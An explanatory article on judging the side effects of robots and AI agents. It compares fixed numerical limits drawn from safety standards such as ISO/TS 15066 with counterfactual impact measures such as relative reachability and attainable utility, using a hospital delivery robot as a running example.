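# Fixed Limits and Counterfactual Baselines for Judging the Side Effects of Robots and AI Agents

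## What are the two ways of judging a side effect?

In research on robots and artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent causes while doing its task but that the task did not require. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal, such as a delivery robot or a program that tidies a disk. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples that show the difference. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the broken eggs are part of the task. If a robot smashes a vase while crossing a room, the broken vase is a side effect, because the robot could have gone round the vase with only a short delay.

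Many side effects fall on bystanders, people affected by the agent who are neither its users nor part of its task. The scoping review *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023) similarly distinguishes a bystander, whose task and goal both differ from the robot's, from a coworker, who has a different task but the same goal. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nurse's robotic assistant that gets in a patient's way. The nurse is the user, and the patient is a bystander who never agreed to the arrangement.

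Side effects occur because designers usually specify only the goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the objective will still omit the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else nobody thought of. Omitting these things gives them no value, so even a tiny gain on the task is enough to justify wrecking them. Making the robot better at the task does not solve this problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the term "side effects" only for those that would remain even if the agent followed the best possible strategy for its reward.

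A designer needs a way to judge side effects without listing every possible one. One way is to check what happens against a numerical limit set in advance. The other is to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise.

### The two tests as formulas

Both ways are easiest to explain in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a robot and the people in a corridor. An action is what the agent does in one time step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is the number the agent receives for an action, and training pushes the agent towards a policy with a high total reward. A no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the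 same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

A fixed limit is a rule of the form

$$g(s_t) \le c \quad \text{at every time } t,$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, $g$ is something measurable in it, and $c$ is the bound. A cap on speed or contact force has this form directly. A minimum distance of 0.5 m takes it after a change of sign: let $g$ be 0.5 minus the distance in metres, and let $c$ be zero. Many of the numbers that robot makers use for $c$ come from safety standards.

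A counterfactual test compares the actual course of events with a chosen alternative, called the baseline. If $s_t$ is the actual state of the world at time $t$ and $s'_t$ is the state at that time in the baseline, a deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between them as a number, $d(s_t; s'_t)$. Several baselines are in use, and the result for the same behaviour depends on which one is chosen.

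The designer can do two things with the number. One is to put a ceiling on it, $d(s_t; s'_t) \le c$, which Amodei and colleagues describe as giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. The other is to subtract it from the reward, so that at each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $a_t$ is the action, and $\beta$ sets the price of a unit of deviation. This is how Krakovna and colleagues write it. Lindner and colleagues use nearly the same expression and say that it covers most proposals in the literature.

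Krakovna and colleagues prefer the penalty because a rule that forbade the agent ever to make its starting state unreachable would stop it from making an omelette. Broken eggs can't be put back together, so the rule would forbid breaking them however large the reward. Under a penalty, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. This works only if the designer has chosen $\beta$ and the rewards so that the agent will break the eggs but not the vase, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

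A fixed limit uses a function $g$ of one state, while a counterfactual test uses a function $d$ of two. A sensor can in principle supply the state that $g$ needs, but the second state in $d$ is usually one that never occurred, so somebody has to predict it. Either kind of test can be strict or lenient. For example, a designer can penalize a robot for each centimetre it comes inside a 0.5 m limit, or set an absolute ceiling on deviation from a baseline.

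### A robot and a nurse in a corridor

Suppose a robot is carrying medicines along a hospital corridor to a ward. A nurse from a different ward is using the same corridor to reach one of her patients. She is a bystander because she didn't send for the robot and its delivery isn't part of her work. The hospital has given the robot one rule about people, which is to stay at least 0.5 m away from them.

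The counterfactual test uses the same corridor without the robot as its baseline, and $d$ counts only the harm to the nurse relative to that baseline, whether lost time, discomfort or a bruised shin. The robot can pass or fail each test, so there are four cases.

| | Nurse no worse off than without the robot | Nurse worse off than without the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Limit kept | (d) The robot passes at 1 m and she walks on at her own pace | (a) The robot passes at 0.6 m, but she has to wait 8 seconds for it |
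| Limit broken | (b) She reaches to within 0.3 m of the parked robot | (c) The robot cuts past at 0.3 m and she jumps back |

In (c) and (d) it makes no difference which test the hospital uses. The tests disagree in (a) and (b).

In case (a), the robot follows the rule fully but still delays the nurse by 8 seconds. The hospital could add a rule about waiting, for example that no person may stand still near the robot for more than 5 seconds, but that rule would also count against the robot when a nurse stops beside it to read a chart. Unlike the nurse in case (a), she would have stopped anyway, but saying so requires a baseline. A fixed limit can approximate the complaint in (a), with some false alarms, but it is hard to see how it could express the complaint exactly.

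The choice of test also changes what the robot does. Suppose that the robot could have let the nurse through first, that this would have made it 5 seconds late, and that its task reward falls by 1 for each second of lateness. A robot with only the 0.5 m rule goes first every time, because both options keep the distance and going first is quicker. A robot that pays $\beta$ for each second the nurse loses compares a penalty of $8\beta$ for going first with a loss of 5 for giving way. It gives way once $\beta$ exceeds 5/8, or 0.625. (The numbers are invented, but any penalty of this kind involves such a trade, and someone has to decide how many seconds of a robot's time a second of a nurse's time is worth.)

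The fixed limit has some justification in case (b), even though the nurse loses nothing. The robot is standing still, and the distance falls to 0.3 m only because she leans over for a box of gloves on the wall. She would have made the same reach in an empty corridor, so her loss is zero, which makes the violation look like a defect of the limit. But a parked robot may start to move, and a safety margin exists partly to guard against what could happen next, so the lack of any loss doesn't prove that nothing was wrong.

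It also matters that $d$ counts only losses. If the robot holds a door open and the nurse arrives 3 seconds early, the actual course differs from the baseline, and a measure that counted every difference would penalise the robot for helping her. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for harms to third parties, so they see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Counting only the nurse's losses comes closer to this aim, but the designer then has to know what counts as a loss to her. Lateness clearly does, but it is harder to tell whether she finds a silent robot behind her unpleasant.

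### Where the tests come from

An early formal treatment contains elements of both tests. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, and asked how a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, could obey it. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

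They proposed two conditions. The first, "dont-disturb", takes a statement $C$, such as "this file either exists or is on tape". If $W_0$ is the world when the agent receives its command and $W_j$ is the world after its $j$-th action, the agent satisfies the condition when

$$\text{if } C \text{ holds in } W_0, \text{ then } C \text{ holds in } W_j, \text{ for every } j \text{ and every instance of } C.$$

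Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against each such condition. Deleting a paper that is not on tape would make $C$ false, so the planner must either copy the paper to tape first or not delete it. If no safe plan exists, the agent refuses the order. The second condition, "restore", is weaker. It applies only once the plan is complete, and the user's goal overrides it if the two conflict. An agent under "restore" may decompress files to search them, but it must compress them again afterwards if it can.

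The statement $C$ resembles a fixed limit because someone writes it down in advance, but the agent is responsible only for violations it adds. If a file that should be private was already readable by others when the agent received the command, the agent need not make it private. The world at the moment of the command is therefore a baseline. Weld and Etzioni could use such a simple baseline because they assumed that only the agent causes change, so without the agent the world would still be as it was at the start. A walking nurse breaks that assumption, and they listed weakening it among their most important open questions.

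*A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner*, which Sisbot and colleagues published in 2007, argues that a robot's path should be safe, socially acceptable, and easy for people to understand. The planner considers where people can go, what they can see, and where they prefer a robot to be in relation to them. A program can calculate these quantities from a proposed path and the people near it, without comparing the scene to one with no robot.

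The counterfactual test took its present form in work on AI safety. Amodei and colleagues began with what they called a very naive version, which penalizes the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the initial one. They recognized that such an agent would resist every change, including changes that other people make, so a corridor robot would score best if the nurse never left the spot where it first saw her. They suggested comparing the agent's results with those of a very passive policy instead, but noted that "passive" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box is not passive in any useful sense.

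Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015, were thinking of much more powerful systems, for which even a goal like filtering spam could be dangerous (shutting down the internet would filter it all). They gave the system the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

in which $u$ is the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ is the weight on the penalty. Their baseline was the world in which the AI had never come on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined the start signal running along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance that the gas would block it. They also put an upper bound on $u$ and none on $R$, so that no success at the task, however great, could pay for an enormous impact. The harder problem was to define $R$ at all, because everything that an agent does or omits changes the future in some respect,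 and most of those changes do not matter.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, still compare the agent's performance with a world without the agent. They call performance detrimental when it produces less value than deploying no agent would. A robot that knocks over a vase performs detrimentally but not catastrophically, so they add a second, usually much lower reference point to measure how bad detrimental performance is. They calculate value as a single total from the designer's preferences, so the nurse's 8 seconds would count only as far as the designer cared about them, and a quicker delivery might cancel them out.

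Yang and colleagues measure harm to a bystander separately from the effect on the user. They use empowerment, which is how much a person's own actions influence what happens next, and define harm as the drop in the bystander's empowerment compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In their simulations, an assistant moves boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursues their own goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so cramped space alone does not explain the losses. These simulations don't show how often a real hospital robot would reduce a nurse's empowerment.

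## How do robots use fixed limits, and where do the numbers come from?

Most of the numerical limits for robots that work close to people come from factory safety standards. Until recently the main source was ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 2016 for robot arms that share a workspace with people. It sets out four operating modes. In one, the arm stands still while a worker is near, and in another, the worker steers it by hand. The other two depend on numerical limits. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm keeps far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people, but only up to a certain force and pressure.

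### Enough distance to stop

Speed and separation monitoring compares the measured distance between robot and person with the shortest distance at which the robot could still stop in time. If the person comes closer than that, the robot has to slow down or stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

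$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The robot's controller takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 s. (Apart from the walking speed, these values are only illustrative.)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
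| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ together: 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Error in the measured position of the person | |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the measured position of the robot | |

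The total is 1.09 m, and more than half of it is the person's own walking.

This is a fixed limit because the rule stays the same even though $S$ changes with speed. In the form $g(s_t) \le c$, $g$ is $S$ minus the measured distance and $c$ is zero. If the robot slows to 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in half the time, and $S$ falls to 0.69 m. Himmelsbach and colleagues explain that the specification lets an engineer either recalculate $S$ as speeds change or put worst-case values into every term and use a single distance throughout. The recalculated distance may use the person's actual speed as well as the robot's. For someone standing still, $S_h$ would then be zero and $S$ would be 0.45 m, which leaves little room if that person steps forward during the 0.4 s the robot needs to react and brake.

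The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855, on where to place light curtains and similar safeguards. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, uses the same speed for three-dimensional sensing zones. The approach speeds in the 2010 edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery -- Positioning of safeguards*, are based on long practical experience and don't cover running, jumping or falling. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in 0.4 s, which would raise $S$ to 1.65 m. A robot that began to react at 1.09 m would still be moving when the runner reached it. Hands can also move faster than a person walks, and the 2024 edition uses 2.0 m/s for the upper limbs, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a page by the safety equipment maker Pilz.

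The formula accounts for positions, speeds and errors, but not for who or what is approaching. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that existing systems can hardly tell a person from a driverless cart, so a passing cart slows the robot just as a worker would. The monitored zone also often reaches into a walkway. They tested thermal cameras so that a robot could keep a smaller distance from carts, where a collision costs only money. The cameras detected people up to 4 m away.

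### How hard a robot may touch a person

Power and force limiting applies where a robot may come into contact with a person. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact. In clamping, or quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the force persists. In a brief impact, or transient contact, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. People generally tolerate more force in an impact than in clamping, so each kind has its own limits.

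Each body region also has separate limits for force and pressure, because a narrow edge can hurt at a force that a broad, soft surface applies harmlessly. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine the two limits in one curve:

$$F(A) = \begin{cases} \hat{p}A & \text{if } A \le \hat{A} \\ \hat{F} & \text{if } A > \hat{A} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the contact area, $\hat{p}$ is the highest permitted pressure, $\hat{F}$ is the highest permitted force, and $\hat{A}$ is the area at which a contact reaches both limits at once. With invented limits of 50 N/cm² and 100 N, $\hat{A}$ is 2 cm². A corner of 1 cm² could then press with at most 50 N, and a pad of 5 cm² or larger with at most 100 N.

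The numbers come largely from experiments in which volunteers reported when a contact began to hurt. For clamping, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. As DGUV describes the procedure, they fixed the body part in position, pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, and increased the force almost linearly. They did this three times at each of 29 sites. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* includes these results for two of the sites:

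| Site | Force at onset of pain: 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Median peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N | 66 N/cm² |
| Index finger pad, non-dominant hand | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N | 185 N/cm² |

These are pain thresholds, and DGUV left it to the standards committee to decide how to use them to set limits. If the committee set the limit for the jaw at the median of 15 N, about half of the people in the study would feel pain at forces the robot was allowed to use. At 9 N, about a tenth of them would. Choosing between these limits requires a judgment about how much pain in how many people is acceptable, which can't be determined from the measurements.

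The onset of pain seems to be a fairly cautious stand-in for injury, at least for clamping. The Mainz researchers recorded only 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported that some people consider the onset of pain an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict force and pressure too much.

The evidence for the other limits was weaker. Behrens and Pliske write that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified values when it published the document. Behrens's institute, Fraunhofer IFF, completed three further studies between 2015 and 2019. They used a hand-cranked plunger to test clamping and a pendulum to test impacts. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles in advance. In the clamping tests they pressed a switch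 at the first slight pain, and in the impact tests they said "stop" when a blow hurt.

Physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because a load there could affect nerves that control vital functions, so these studies provide no limit for one of the places where a robot could do the most damage. The physicians also screened the volunteers for existing conditions that might put them at risk or distort the results. These checks are necessary in such an experiment, but they exclude some of the people who would most need a limit.

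### Which robots the standards cover

Most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 are now in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025). Its annex on separation distance is normative (required), while its annex on contact limits is only informative (guidance). The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that is harmless with a foam gripper can be dangerous with a knife. The United States has adopted the text as R15.06-2025, and Canada is preparing to do the same, according to *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025).

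The ISO 10218 series does not cover a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. It excludes healthcare and service robots, among other types, and the hazards of movement when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

The standard in force for robots among the public is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers robots such as mobile servants, for users of any age or capability, but when ISO published it, there were no exhaustive and internationally recognized data on pain or injury from impacts.

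ISO has been revising it, and the new version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It also covers professional and commercial service robots, which would seem to include the hospital's delivery robot unless it counts as a medical device. The draft ISO circulated in 2024 has clauses on collisions, mental stress, autonomous decisions, and people's awareness of the robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the revision lacks binding criteria and test methods for hazards that arise from how a robot and a person affect each other.

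The separation formula assumes that a robot is safe once it has stopped, but a two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, it may fall. A humanoid 1.7 m tall that topples towards someone 1.09 m away could hit them, even though its feet stopped in time.

ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around and that ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites. The resulting committee draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to keep their balance. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and publication is planned for about May 2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that are closed to the public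 or have restricted access.

Research does not yet fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety, with fewer on standards or on social and ethical effects. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather argues that existing standards overlook emotional influence and untrained users as well as balance.

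### Limits inside planners and learning agents

Many different movements can satisfy a safety standard, so the robot's software has to choose among them. It can use fixed limits for this choice too, and these are often based on social rather than medical considerations.

The best-known distances come from proxemics, the study of how people use the space between them. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished intimate distance (up to about 0.45 m), personal distance (about 0.45 to 1.2 m), social distance (about 1.2 to 3.6 m) and public distance (anything farther). A designer can use one of these boundaries as the radius of a zone around each person that the robot must not enter. The hospital's 0.5 m rule would keep the robot just outside Hall's intimate distance. But Hall was describing distances between people, not between people and machines. His sample consisted mainly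 of middle-class adults from the north-eastern United States, and he warned against generalizing his distances to all people.

A social radius also cannot replace a stopping distance. With the reaction time, braking and measurement errors from the earlier example, a 0.5 m gap is enough for a walking person only if the robot moves at about 0.23 m/s or slower.

A planner can penalize closeness to people, as the human-aware planner of Sisbot and colleagues does, and accept a closer pass to avoid a long detour. It can instead enforce a minimum distance as a hard constraint, however much time a closer pass would save. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* uses a hard constraint, restricting the arm's workspace to a safe region above the cutting board during both planning and execution. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a planner by Palleschi and colleagues that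 continually checks the robot's motion against ISO/TS 15066. If the robot would have to slow down, the planner looks for another path with a lower risk of injury and an acceptable speed.

A control barrier function applies a constraint at the level of individual movements. It is a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in every permitted state and negative in every forbidden one. The controller allows only actions $a$ for which

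$$\dot{h}(s, a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition holds from a permitted state onwards, $h$ never becomes negative.

For the hospital robot, let $h = D - 0.5$, where $D$ is its distance from the nurse in metres. If she stands still and the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha(D - 0.5)$. With $\alpha$ set at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away and at 0.2 m/s from 0.7 m, but at 0.5 m it has to stop. Controllers often use this condition as a filter. The planner proposes an action $a_{\text{plan}}$, and the filter picks the permitted action closest to it:

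$$\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{plan}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(s, a) \ge -\alpha\, h(s).$$

The guarantee holds only if the robot has a permitted action to pick. If the nurse is 1.5 m away and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s or more, which it can't do with a wall behind it. The distance then falls below the limit, regardless of who caused the approach. This simple version also assumes the robot can change its speed instantly. A heavier robot needs a function that includes its braking distance.

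An agent that learns by trial and error can have a limit in its training objective instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$ alongside its reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the total cost. Training then looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

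The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for the average over many runs under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually slightly below 1, gives later rewards and costs less weight. Suppose that the cost is 1 for each second the robot spends within 0.5 m of a person, and that the budget is 2 seconds per delivery. (Ignore discounting here.)

A common training method subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, raising $\lambda$ when the agent exceeds its budget and lowering it when the agent stays below. $\lambda$ works like the penalty weight $\beta$ in a counterfactual test, but the designer doesn't have to choose it. The designer chooses how many seconds of closeness are acceptable, and training finds the $\lambda$ that keeps the agent within that limit. The cost depends on how close the robot actually came, so the method needs no baseline.

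A budget on the average is a weaker guarantee than a limit that holds at every moment. A robot that stays clear of people on nine deliveries and crowds a patient for 20 seconds on the tenth averages 2 seconds per delivery, so it meets its budget. The agent may also exceed the budget many times before it learns to meet it, which is a good reason to do the early training in simulation.

### Where fixed limits fall short

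A limit protects only against harms that somebody has thought to measure. ISO 10218-2 states that robot applications are too varied for a list of all significant hazards, so it calls for a risk assessment of each application. This can work in a factory cell where an engineer knows the machine, the task and the workers, but it is harder in a home or a hospital, where the layout and the people keep changing.

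The robot can stay within every limit in this section while the nurse waits 8 seconds for it to pass. Standards can expand to cover less physical hazards, as the draft revision of ISO 13482 does with mental stress, but listing a hazard does not set a numerical limit for it. A force sensor can detect 15 N at a person's jaw, but it is much less clear how to measure mental stress or where its limit should be.

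Lee's point that robots and people affect each other also means that a distance rule can't distinguish a robot that keeps clear of people from one that people have learned to avoid. If nurses learned to press themselves against the wall whenever the robot came, the measured distances would increase and the record would contain fewer breaches, even though the nurses were the ones keeping clear.

The people near a robot may also differ from those on whom the numbers are based. DGUV warned that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people, whom a hospital robot will meet. Age played only a minor role in the Mainz results, but the oldest subject was 66, so this finding may not hold for a patient of 85. Similarly, under the 2024 draft of the ISO 13482 revision, anyone using data from ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s figure, has to consider whether the data suit the intended users,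 especially elderly people and children.

Pain thresholds vary widely between people, even within a single study. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a 2022 clinical trial, the pressure at which pain began at one body point ranged from 1.89 to 82.58 N/cm². Without the most and least sensitive tenths of the subjects, the range was still 6.64 to 47.55 N/cm². A single limit for this point will either allow pressure that hurts some people or be far stricter than others need.

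A hospital could respond by choosing a much lower limit. This is probably the best use of a fixed limit when the data are poor. The robot would be slower, but the hospital would not need to know each patient's threshold. It would still have to choose the limit without measurements of frail people, and volunteers with serious conditions are hard to test ethically. Lee asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the reference point, and argues that older people have too little say in the committees that decide.

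Robots also tend to run at their limits, because their designers want them to be productive. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* emphasizes keeping the protective distance as short as possible so that the robot does not slow down unnecessarily. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, a system locates people in a workspace and sets the robot's speed to the maximum allowed.

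An optimizing planner does the same without being told to. If passing the nurse at 1 m takes a third of a second longer than passing at 0.5 m, a planner with only a 0.5 m constraint and a reward for speed chooses 0.5 m. Its reward includes nothing for leaving her more room, so it does this even if the corridor is otherwise empty and the delivery is not urgent.

Whether it is a problem for a robot to operate right at its limit depends on what the number already includes. The separation formula allows for the person's approach and for errors in both measured positions, so a robot that operates at $S$ is using the formula as intended, provided the person does not run. A personal-space radius usually has no such allowance. If the robot aims for exactly 0.5 m and its errors are equally likely in either direction, it will come closer than 0.5 m on about half of its passes. A designer who knows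 the error is at most 0.1 m can widen the radius to 0.6 m, and the robot will then stay at least 0.5 m from the nurse even when it aims for exactly 0.6 m.

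## How do impact measures compare the world with what would have happened?

An impact measure is a counterfactual test that doesn't require a list of possible harms. It penalizes the agent for any change to the world, so the task reward must outweigh the penalty for changes the task requires. At each step the agent receives $r - \beta d$, where $r$ is the task reward, $d$ is the deviation from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of deviation.

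Krakovna and colleagues accept that a constraint works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, as when an engineer caps the force on a person's jaw. Otherwise the constraint has to be general, like a ban on irreversible change, which would forbid making an omelette. Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty with a given $\beta$ corresponds to an implied constraint, in the sense that the same policy is best under both. But a designer who picks $\beta$ doesn't know beforehand what that constraint will be.

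The baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and a bad choice of either can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Three baselines

The agent's actions take the world through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_t$. The starting-state baseline is $s_0$. The inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$, the state the world would have reached at time $t$ if the agent had taken only no-ops from the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is $s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state the world would have reached if the agent had acted as it did up to $s_{t-1}$ and then taken a no-op. The number in brackets is the time at which the agent stopped acting.

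Suppose the hospital robot sets off at 10:00 and each step lasts a minute. During the first minute, it pushes a linen trolley out of its way. During the second, a nurse eats a sandwich that was on a table. During the third, the robot just drives on.

| Baseline | The baseline world at 10:03 | What counts as deviation at 10:03 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Trolley in place, sandwich uneaten, robot at its starting point | The trolley, the sandwich and the robot's whole journey |
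| Inaction | Trolley in place, sandwich eaten, robot at its starting point | The trolley and the robot's whole journey |
| Stepwise inaction | Trolley moved, sandwich eaten, robot one minute further back | The last minute of driving |

Only the starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for the nurse's lunch. The inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the moved trolley every minute until somebody puts it back, while the stepwise baseline does so only once, at 10:01, and then treats the trolley's new position as normal.

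*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) traces each baseline to an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody put the world in good order before the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way at the start lead to good outcomes. The stepwise baseline also allows for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does, so it fits a nurse in a corridor much better than the other two do.

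None of the three baselines removes the robot from the scene. A robot that has taken only no-ops since 10:00 is still standing somewhere, and the nurse may have to walk round it. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody ever switches the system on, is slightly different because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

### Three deviation measures

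The deviation measures in this literature depend on what the agent could still bring about from a given state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state five steps away has a reachability of about 0.95. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the number of steps doesn't matter, and in a world without chance $R$ is 1 if the agent can ever get to $y$ and 0 if it can't.

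The simplest measure is unreachability, the difficulty of getting from the actual state to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability compares the two states by everything the agent could reach from them:

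$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i),\, 0\big).$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are all the possible states of the world. Each adds to the sum only if it is now harder to reach than it would be from the baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues work this out for a four-state world with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. Here the baseline is the state with both vases intact, the agent breaks the first vase, and $\gamma_r = 1$.

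| State to be reached | Reachability from the baseline | Reachability after the break | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The losses add up to 2, and dividing by the four states gives a deviation of 1/2. If the agent breaks both vases, it can reach only the last state, and the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

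Relative reachability distinguishes one broken vase from two, but its scale is odd because each broken vase adds half as much to the deviation as the one before. However many vases there are, breaking $k$ of them leaves a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the states within reach, so the deviation is $1 - 2^{-k}$. The first broken vase adds 0.5 and the tenth adds about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has almost no reason to avoid breaking another. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could correct the scale if the right weights are known.

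Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions, each of which stands for a goal that the agent might have had:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

$V_r(s)$ is the maximum total discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if $r$ were its goal. If $\mathcal{R}$ holds one function per vase, and each gives a reward of 1 for every step that its vase is intact, then breaking the tenth vase adds the same penalty as breaking the first.

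### Counting losses or counting all changes

The formula for relative reachability uses $\max(\cdot, 0)$, so only losses are penalized, while the one for attainable utility uses an absolute value, so gains are penalized too. Either function can be used in either measure. Suppose that a cleaner's cart would have broken the second vase, and that the agent saves that vase but breaks the first. Relative reachability as written gives a penalty of 1/4. With an absolute value in place of the maximum, it gives 1/2, because the penalty now includes the rescue as well as the breakage.

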